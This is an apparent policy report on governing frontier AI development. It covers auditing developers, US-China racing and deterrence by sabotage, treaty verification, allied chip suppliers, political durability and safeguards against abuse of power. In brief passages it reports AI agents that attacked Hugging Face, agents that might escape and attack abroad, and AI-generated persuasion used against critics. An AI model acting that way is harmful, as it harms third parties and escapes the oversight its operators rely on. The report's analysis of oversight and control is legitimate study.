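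Aviation is a more worrying precedent, especially since Amodei's proposal for AI is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying new planes. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight control software, and that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification work to notice. A government that delegates this work still needs people who understand the technology well enough to catch a false or incomplete report.

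Checking auditors' work takes far fewer people than doing all of it. Suppose outside auditors examine each of the seven developers four times a year, and government specialists repeat the critical parts of every audit. If each repeat takes four people three weeks, the 28 audits require 336 person-weeks of government work a year, or about eight full-time specialists working 42 weeks each. Even a small agency could hire eight specialists, though watching the data centers would require more staff.

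An agency could save a little more by repeating only a random quarter of the audits. A developer that hid something in one audit would then have a 75% chance of getting away with it, falling to 32% if it hid something in all four audits in a year. That risk may be acceptable for routine compute records, where the regulator can punish a violation later. It is far too high for a decision to let a dangerous new model run its own research, which may be impossible to reverse. For such decisions, the government should repeat every audit before the developer goes ahead.

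The government also has to control who audits developers, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that asks awkward questions. The regulator should assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers. Government specialists need to see the same evidence as the auditors. For example, an official who could read only the published version of METR's assessment of Anthropic would have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

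## Predicting how rivals and allies will respond

Inspectors can enforce a rule on companies in their own country but not on companies elsewhere, so a strategy also depends on how other governments respond. A rival can race harder, obstruct the strategy, agree to limits on its own development, or do all three at once. In 2026, China kept improving its models, left the US government complaining of mineral shortages, and agreed to talks on AI risks.

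### Racing, obstructing or agreeing

A rival is likely to race harder if it thinks that it can win or that losing would be unbearable. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks in September because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If Beijing believes this, it has little reason to slow down.

A rival that races harder does the most damage to pacing by the US alone. Suppose American research runs at half of China's speed, so that a six-month lead lasts 12 months. If China then doubles the compute it spends on frontier research, its research becomes about 1.4 times as fast by the square-root rule, and the lead lasts less than seven months. A national project also fails if the rival overtakes it. Regulated private development is less vulnerable because its main purpose is to catch dangerous products at home, though politicians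 would face pressure to relax the rules.

Obstruction is likely when the rival controls something the other country needs, or fears that it is about to fall behind for good. China's best-tested means of obstruction is trade. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would effectively end its export controls on these minerals and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. Ten months later, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) that the two governments were still working on American concerns about shortages.

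This pressure has already affected chip policy. The US suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies as part of the 2025 truce, which now runs until January 10, 2027. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of disrupted trade was reshaping American export controls generally. Beijing can also order its companies to ignore American rules. It did so after the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

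But rivals do not always retaliate. Washington restricted rented computing three days before Trump and Xi met in November, and the meeting was still friendly. Trade retaliation threatens any strategy that relies on chip controls for a lead. Sabotage and military force mainly threaten a national project, because such a project gives rivals the strongest reason to attack.

A rival is more likely to agree to limits if it fears the technology itself, expects to lose a race, or can check that the other side is complying. A halt fails if a rival refuses to join. It also fails if a rival signs and then cheats, because the cheater keeps advancing while the others have stopped.

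### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues turn the danger of obstruction into a strategy. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A state starts a project to build superintelligence before anyone else and gain lasting dominance.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whether or not the project keeps control of the system. Its owner could use a controlled superintelligence against them, and an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone.
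3. The rivals spy on the project to learn how close it is.
4. If it gets too close, they disrupt it, starting with the mildest method likely to work.
5. The first state expects all this and decides that the project is not worth attempting.

The mildest attacks are covert. A rival can bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with training data, or hack a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the rival can launch an open cyberattack on a data center's cooling system or power plant, then strike the data center with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

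The strategy requires each side to see the other's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is fairly easy, because a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They oppose trying to make companies impenetrable to a superpower's spies, which could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies.

Each side must also be able to disrupt the other's project. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the US and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable.

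Finally, both sides have to know which actions would provoke a response. A rival should be able to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service, and to recognise a limited act of sabotage as limited. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, let each other inspect data centers, and build the largest ones far from cities. The clearest threshold is probably fully automated AI research, which they think would very likely end in loss of control if a state pursued it at full speed.

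### Whether the threat would hold

These conditions can be fairly likely one by one and still give weak deterrence. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of seeing the project in time, then an 80% chance of recognising that it has crossed the line, and then an 80% chance of disrupting it. The chance *q* that sabotage succeeds is about 51%. If winning is worth *W* and sabotage costs the racing state *C*, that state holds back only when

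*qC* > (1 − *q*)*W*.

If a state faces a 51% chance of sabotage, the threat will deter it only if sabotage would hurt almost as much as winning would help. A spoiled training run would hurt far less than world dominance would help, so the threat has to include something worse, which raises the risk of war.

Fast progress makes it hard to keep the first of these chances high. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, automated research makes progress ten times as fast, so a decade of development takes a year. If a rival took three months to notice, confirm and decide, the project would make 30 months' worth of progress in that time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spies alone. Inspections help only if the inspectors are in place before progress speeds up.

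Sabotage may also only delay an AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. AI developers save copies of a model throughout training and can restart from the last good one. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a delay, because they want a standoff that gives states time and a reason to agree on verification. But a rival would have to keep attacking for as long as the standoff lasted, and each attack could escalate the conflict.

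Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a threat, because it works best when the victim does not notice it and a threat has to be visible. Training runs often fail by chance, which gives saboteurs cover but also means that a government may mistake a warning for a software bug, or a bug for an attack. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous such confusion is. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress, and that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself causes accidents because competitors cut corners. Karl Mueller points out that threats to punish an attacker are much less effective when nobody can prove who carried out the attack.

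James Fearon questions the motive for sabotage. He argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or block every missile. Nobody could realistically test such an attack, and the defender could respond with decoys, other ways of delivering a bomb, or systems cut off from any network. If a nuclear power can always retaliate, a rival's superintelligence threatens its survival less, so it has less reason to risk a war to stop its development. The same argument weakens the case for a national project, which depends on AI giving a country a decisive advantage. But Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of a disarming strike could still provoke an attack.

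A state that fears a rival's project may still decide not to attack it. The US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, then let China build the bomb. Deterrence by sabotage is more convincing as a warning that a national project could be attacked than as a way to restrain every AI power for years. Neither the US nor China has publicly said what kind of AI project it would attack, so the third condition does not yet hold.

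### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement to pace or halt development needs evidence about four things. The readiness ratings below are rough, because nobody has tried these methods against a state determined to cheat.

| What to check | Main methods | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips:** nobody has a large undeclared stock | Sales records, inventories, location checks, proof that old chips were destroyed | Records of new chips could start soon, but existing chips are a serious gap |
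| **Data centers:** every large site is on the list | Satellite images, power use, tamper-evident cameras, visits | Mostly existing technology, but small sites are easy to miss |
| **Training runs:** none exceeds the limit | Records kept by chips, limits on linking chips together, inspection of code | Mostly prototypes |
| **Research:** nobody is pursuing forbidden methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Methods exist, but none is reliable |

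Chips could, for example, prove roughly where they are by answering signals from several known points. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if an answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the owner can add a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to place a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometers, usually enough to identify the country. It fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

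Chips could also require a regular digital permit to keep working, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that engineers could adapt through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Hendrycks and colleagues propose these measures mainly against smugglers and do not claim they would be perfectly secure. A treaty would also have to cover Chinese-designed chips, and neither government is likely to accept a switch that would let the other turn off its data centers.

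The chips already in China would make a halt harder to verify than new ones would. The gap between the high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is large enough for about 13 training runs of 100,000 chips each. A halt could begin with an honest declaration of the chips already in China, but inspectors would have no reliable total to check it against.

To tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, inspectors would have to look inside data centers, where companies and armies keep their secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar and intertwined that inspectors would have to see too much. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector. It would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility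 was following the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both countries would have to trust that neither had tampered with the system.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a way around the dead zone: a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant systems and shut others out of valuable markets. This could make limits on military AI easier to check, but it would not reveal an unsafe civilian training run. For pacing or a halt, verifying large data centers looks achievable within a few years if both governments cooperate, but verifying research does not.

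### Whether China would accept a deal

Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the US has to pair its offer of a mutual deal with a threat to hold back Chinese AI.

China's response to a proposed limit on AI development depends heavily on the form of the limit. If both countries agree to develop AI at the same speed, a six-month American lead never closes. If they agree on a ceiling that no model may exceed, China can catch up by reaching it six months after the US. China would probably find a ceiling much easier to accept, but the US would have to give up its lead in models.

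Chip controls are the obvious way to carry out the threat. The square-root rule implies that Chinese research in 2027 would be about 24% slower under Rhodium Group's strict scenario than under its transactional one. A threat of this size could influence Beijing's decision, though it would not make racing hopeless. The threat also works only if Washington is willing to lift the controls in return for a deal, because Beijing gains nothing by agreeing if it expects them to stay whatever it does.

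Chinese officials may also see a deal as a trap. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing about nuclear weapons. An American said that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to work toward coordinating on them, and a Chinese counterpart replied that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) made the opposing case in July in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They think China wants AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey the treaty while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore it. The second is that China is behind, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and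 to Soviet behavior during the Cold War.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors cannot verify limits on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design without any change in the inventory. They warn that cooperation can spread a technology, as when President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program trained people who later worked on nuclear weapons. In their view, the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing the arguments about inspection and Atoms for Peace.

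The warning about cheating is serious, but how well Cold War treaties held depended heavily on verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program in violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which included intrusive inspections, the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The example of the legal brief shows that inspectors cannot control how people use a model. It is much weaker evidence against a limit on training, since inspectors can count chips without knowing what the model will write.

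Both arguments imply that China would welcome a deal that slows the US and lets China catch up. They differ on whether the US should ever offer one. The answer depends on how dangerous unrestrained development is and how well inspectors could detect cheating. A country has reason to give up its lead in exchange for limits on AI development that it can verify if it thinks its own AI might escape control, but not if it fears only China.

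Governments could start by sharing information about AI risks and how to test for them, without expecting an agreement at first, as MacCarthy suggests in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also favors talks, but wants them narrow and backed by maximum pressure, because it sees little willingness in China to make and keep firm commitments on AI safety. Sharing information is a low-risk way to learn whether China will cooperate, provided that officials don't reveal how to build the dangerous systems they are discussing.

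### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). That agreement gave Trump and Xi a modest precedent when they discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Officials then planned talks for September, which would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

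At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments announced the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

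At their summit, Trump and Xi did not agree to restrict AI development. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before the meeting Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too. Yet The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's appeal is a reason to test China's interest in limits, but it required no concession from China and does not show that China would admit inspectors.

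Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave out smaller operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Compliance would be hard to check, because an officer who approves every target a computer suggests is technically involved.

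Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they may decide what happens to the trade truce.

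Neither summit produced a limit on compute, training or research, or a right to inspect a data center. The agreement that a halt needs therefore doesn't exist yet, and the US would have to pace its AI development on its own for now. The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent built in one country attacked computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that the agent had escaped, before anyone mistook the attack for an act of war.

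### Allies that make the chips

American chip controls depend on companies in a few friendly countries. The timing estimates below are rough and assume that one government openly stops cooperating while the others keep cooperating.

| Supplier | What its companies make | How soon defection would help China |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips | Within about a year, because the factories already exist |
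| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory | Within about a year, because memory is Huawei's main bottleneck |
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | After several years, because China would have to install the machines and learn to use them |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron and others make chipmaking equipment and materials | Quickly for parts and chemicals, more slowly for new factories |

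A Dutch defection would therefore hardly affect a one-year slowdown, but it could ruin a halt that had to last decades. South Korean memory chips could matter within months of delivery. If an ally's defection shifted Chinese chip production from slow to fast growth in Rhodium Group's strict scenario, then by the square-root rule, Chinese research in 2030 would be about 1.8 times as fast as without it.

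An ally can also leak technology unintentionally. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei years earlier. Washington claims authority over many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology, which discourages allies from openly defying its controls. Dodge and Hochberg nevertheless point out that the US cannot enforce controls on chokepoints such as lithography by itself. It needs foreign officials to inspect shipments and foreign companies to stop servicing machines they have already sold.

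Those companies lose Chinese customers by cooperating, and the US government has made that loss harder to justify. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some restricted AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A Lawfare podcast discussed the harm this could do to the coalition behind the controls. Dutch or South Korean ministers could reasonably object to their own companies giving up sales to China while the US government profits from American companies' sales there.

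China can also punish an ally directly. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the company's chips, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. Nexperia makes simple chips, not AI processors, but the episode suggests an ally may give way quickly once factories at home are at risk. The US could make its allies more dependable by sharing the cost of lost sales and keeping stocks of the parts China is most likely to withhold.

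Taiwan is the most important supplier and the most exposed. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported in September that a White House review was holding up more than $14 billion of arms sales to Taiwan, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China. If the US gave up support for Taiwan in return for Chinese limits on AI, it could endanger the factories that give it its lead in compute. A blockade would cut off most new American AI chips, while SMIC could keep making Huawei's chips on the mainland. American companies would keep the chips they already had, but the US could no longer count on its compute advantage growing.

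## Checking that political support will last and power will not be abused

Voters can abandon a strategy just as allies can, and a longer strategy gives them more chances. A one-year slowdown that began in early 2027 would end before the next federal election, in November 2028. A ten-year slowdown would have to last through five congressional elections and three presidential ones. If each congressional election had an 80% chance of leaving enough supporters in office, the slowdown would have a 33% chance of surviving all five.

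Those odds depend on the form of the policy. A president can revoke an executive order on their first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, and a president who supports it can veto the repeal. Advocates of a long-term strategy therefore gain a lot from passing a law while they have the votes, although a later Congress could still cut the agency's budget.

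### What voters want, and how much they care

Recent American polls find wide support for controls. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) cites an October Reuters poll in which most voters said the government was not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. The article does not give the poll's wording or sample size. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

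Asking the same question for years gives better evidence of lasting opinion than a single poll. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. This concern has lasted, but the question does not measure support for slowing development or what people would give up for it.

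Few people vote based on AI policy. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena that let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers. A politician who drops a promise to regulate AI therefore risks few votes, at least until something goes badly wrong.

Opposition to data centers is more intense. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building them locally. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes have legal force, so they will remain in effect even if public opinion changes. But they are weak evidence of support for pacing, because people can oppose a data center over its electricity use and have no view on automated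 research.

A ban on data centers also differs from pacing because it limits everyday use of AI along with frontier research, and it reduces the American lead in compute if China keeps building. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. IFP cites the risk of such badly reasoned measures as one reason to prepare a more careful policy now.

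Growing dependence on AI could turn opinion against restraint. Barnett expects the visible drawbacks of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and private life, where some people already use it for companionship. Investors will also have funded data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving. A strategy that lets people keep using existing AI should therefore keep its support longer than one that takes it away.

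### Money for and against controls

Two networks of political groups, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total AI spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

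By June, groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups favoring lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in the state. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks' other results are a poor measure of their influence. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office during the primaries counted 25 wins and one loss among the Leading the Future candidates whose races were over. A group can build such a record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. The largest amount was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's groups spent on a Republican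 Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That may be true of this election, but the industry still has influence. The $79 million is about 0.1% of what Microsoft alone spent on data centers in 2025, so companies could easily spend far more if a bill threatened their plans. They can also lobby legislators directly, long after voters have stopped paying attention. Barnett adds that companies could use their own models for persuasion, and cites a case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

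### The employees' letter

The July statement on pacing drew signatures quickly. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Five days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including those of Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found another AI company.

Critics suspected that the signatories wanted rules that would shut out competitors, or were advertising how powerful their products were. O'Callahan, who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere. But a company can endorse a statement for commercial reasons even if its employees sincerely support it.

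Some of the support seems to have been a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure, only a week earlier, that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The signatories also chose to sign, so their number does not show what share of frontier employees agree.

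Still, the letter is better evidence of lasting support than most polls, because the signatories know the technology and 867 of them had signed by the end of the first day. They ask only for the tools to pace development, which is a small burden on the companies. It would be stronger evidence if the same people and their employers accepted a binding cap. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders may be less patient with a slowdown than its current leaders are.

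### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. AI decided few votes, but the result changed who can write the laws. Representative Lori Trahan plans to push for independent testing of leading models and clearer liability for harm. Democratic committee chairs will be able to make executives testify under oath without the president's approval.

Passing a law is much harder. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

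Hashim nevertheless expects a strong bill to pass in the first few months of 2027, arguing that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump and companies will soften their opposition. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year. These routes are plausible, but four senators are much easier to find than 11, so the forecast depends mostly on Trump changing his mind. The new majority is secure for two years, which is long enough to pass a law and begin hiring inspectors but far too short to sustain a halt for decades.

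### How a national project concentrates power

The powers that make a strategy durable also make it dangerous if they are abused. A national project would bring the best researchers, most of the chips and the only copies of the strongest models under one chain of command. It might not have to buy the companies to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would be legal.

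Leaders who abuse power today need many people to help them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents, and programmers can quit. If AI systems do those jobs and obey whoever controls the project, a small group could abuse power without their help. Secrecy makes the danger worse because courts, legislators and journalists cannot object to instructions they never see.

Leaving development to companies does not remove this danger. IFP points out that a company that automates its research could use much more capable models internally than it sells, and gain a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or business. But a company usually has competitors and a government that can regulate it. A national project would have no domestic competitor, and no outside regulator unless Congress created one.

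### How licensing can favor some companies and punish others

Licensing is a smaller power, but officials would use it far more often. Much of the cost of complying is the same for every developer. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. A compute threshold exempts most small companies, but the cost still falls on a newcomer just as it becomes a serious competitor.

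Officials can also use a licence against a company they dislike. *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values* recounts how the US Defense Department canceled a contract with Anthropic, which had refused to let its AI run attacks without human control. The department later reached an agreement with OpenAI that allows such use. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees protested in an open letter that accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

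A government is entitled to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic could lose that contract and still sell to everyone else. Under a licensing system, officials in the same dispute could threaten its whole business. The contract dispute does not show that the June order restricting Anthropic's models was retaliation, but a company has no way to prove retaliation when officials do not publish the standard they apply.

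### What the safeguards cost

The table sets out the main proposals with rough estimates of what each would cost.

| Safeguard | Abuse it limits | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by courts | Orders that exceed the law or target a critic | Low if judges review an emergency order afterward, high if they must approve it first | Officials have to show a judge their evidence |
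| Oversight by legislators | Hidden changes in a project's purpose | Low for briefings, high if Congress votes on each step | More people know the secrets and could leak them |
| Several developers | One group controlling the only advanced system | High, because they divide the chips | More sites to guard against spies |
| A board with binding authority over a central project | Leaders pressing on despite danger | Moderate | Low, since only a few more people need clearance |
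| Protected channels for dissent | Illegal orders and concealed risks | Low | Moderate, because more staff can pass on what they know |

If a project were split among three developers with equal shares of the chips, each would do research at about 58% of the single project's speed, by the square-root rule. But each developer could test the others' systems, and nobody could seize all the advanced models by taking over one organisation.

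Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the board, through which Congress would give technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what the systems may do. Staff would report to it every few months, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever "effective compute" (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) grew by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two and Anthropic's a factor of four. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and work stopped for two weeks at each review, reviews would take up about 6.6 weeks for each year of development with a factor of two, and about 3.3 weeks with a factor of four. The factor of two would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead in a year, a significant but bearable loss.

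To speed up emergency warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up for urgent threats. In its first year, that system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The proposal also includes an internal audit team, a representative who can dispute decisions on behalf of staff without naming them, and plans for responding to an attempted power grab from inside the project.

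Each safeguard can fail without obvious signs. The secret court that oversees American intelligence surveillance approved more than 99% of requests in its first three decades, usually after hearing only the government's side. Legislators may lack the expertise to question a briefing, and a president who can fire the members of a board can replace them with loyalists. For a national project, the binding board and the channels for dissent seem the most worthwhile safeguards, if Congress creates them at the start, because nobody outside can impose rules on the project once it has a system that can override its opponents.

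A national strategy also needs safeguards against abuse of the powers it creates. Inspectors who can see what every large data center is doing could use that access to steal trade secrets or spy on users. Barnett wants monitoring that can distinguish training from inference without revealing much else. This would limit abuse and make companies and rival states more willing to accept monitoring.

### Who should set the pace

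Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, objected sharply to Amodei's September call for pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that slowing the race is a good idea, but thinks companies should not design the limits. Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows, and Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way.

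Karpf mainly criticizes the plan to place outside evaluators inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If the company pays them as much as its own engineers, they depend on it, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

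The reply is that only the companies can act immediately. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, whereas a company can move researchers and chips to other work within days. Some state lawmakers, who regulate the industry themselves, made this argument in a letter published by the New York State Assembly. They called on companies to set up a mutual pacing agreement immediately and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

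Companies can act faster than governments, which is a good reason to let them start controlling AI development themselves, but not to leave it to them permanently. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, so even a voluntary agreement could need the government's approval. Karpf is right that evaluators without legal backing are a weak check, since a company under pressure can ask them to leave.

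An interim agreement could still have some force. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could be much more aggressive with AI companies under its existing powers, which cover deceptive promises to the public. The promises would have to be specific, because the commission could not enforce a vague one to develop AI responsibly. If companies published a cap on the compute they use for research and then secretly exceeded it, the commission could take them to court without waiting for Congress.

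## Combining the judgments into one estimate

An analyst judges each of a strategy's conditions separately, but a president deciding whether to adopt the strategy wants to know how likely all the necessary conditions are to hold at once. That probability depends on how likely each condition is and on how the conditions affect one another.

### Five conditions, each 80% likely

A hypothetical government plans to slow down its frontier companies for a year. The plan works only if the legislature passes a law, the regulator hires inspectors in time, companies obey, allies keep chipmaking equipment from rivals, and political support lasts the year. The analyst thinks each of these five conditions is 80% likely.

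If each of the five conditions is 80% likely and they are independent, so that meeting one does not change the chances of the others, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Small errors in the inputs change this result a lot. It would be 17% if each condition were 70% likely, and 59% if each were 90% likely.

These conditions are probably not independent, because all five depend on how determined the country's leaders are. Say there is a 70% chance that political resolve is strong, which makes each condition 95% likely. If resolve is weak, each is only 45% likely. Each condition is still 80% likely overall:

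0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80

But all five now hold together much more often:

0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.55

The total is higher because each success is evidence of strong resolve. Once the law passes, the chance that resolve is strong rises from 70% to 83%, which raises the chance that the regulator hires in time from 80% to 87%.

| Condition | Chance that it and all earlier ones hold, if independent | Chance that it holds once all earlier ones do, if all depend on resolve | Chance that it and all earlier ones hold, if all depend on resolve |
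|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Inspectors hired | 64% | 87% | 69% |
| Companies obey | 51% | 91% | 63% |
| Allies cooperate | 41% | 93% | 58% |
| Support lasts | 33% | 94% | 55% |

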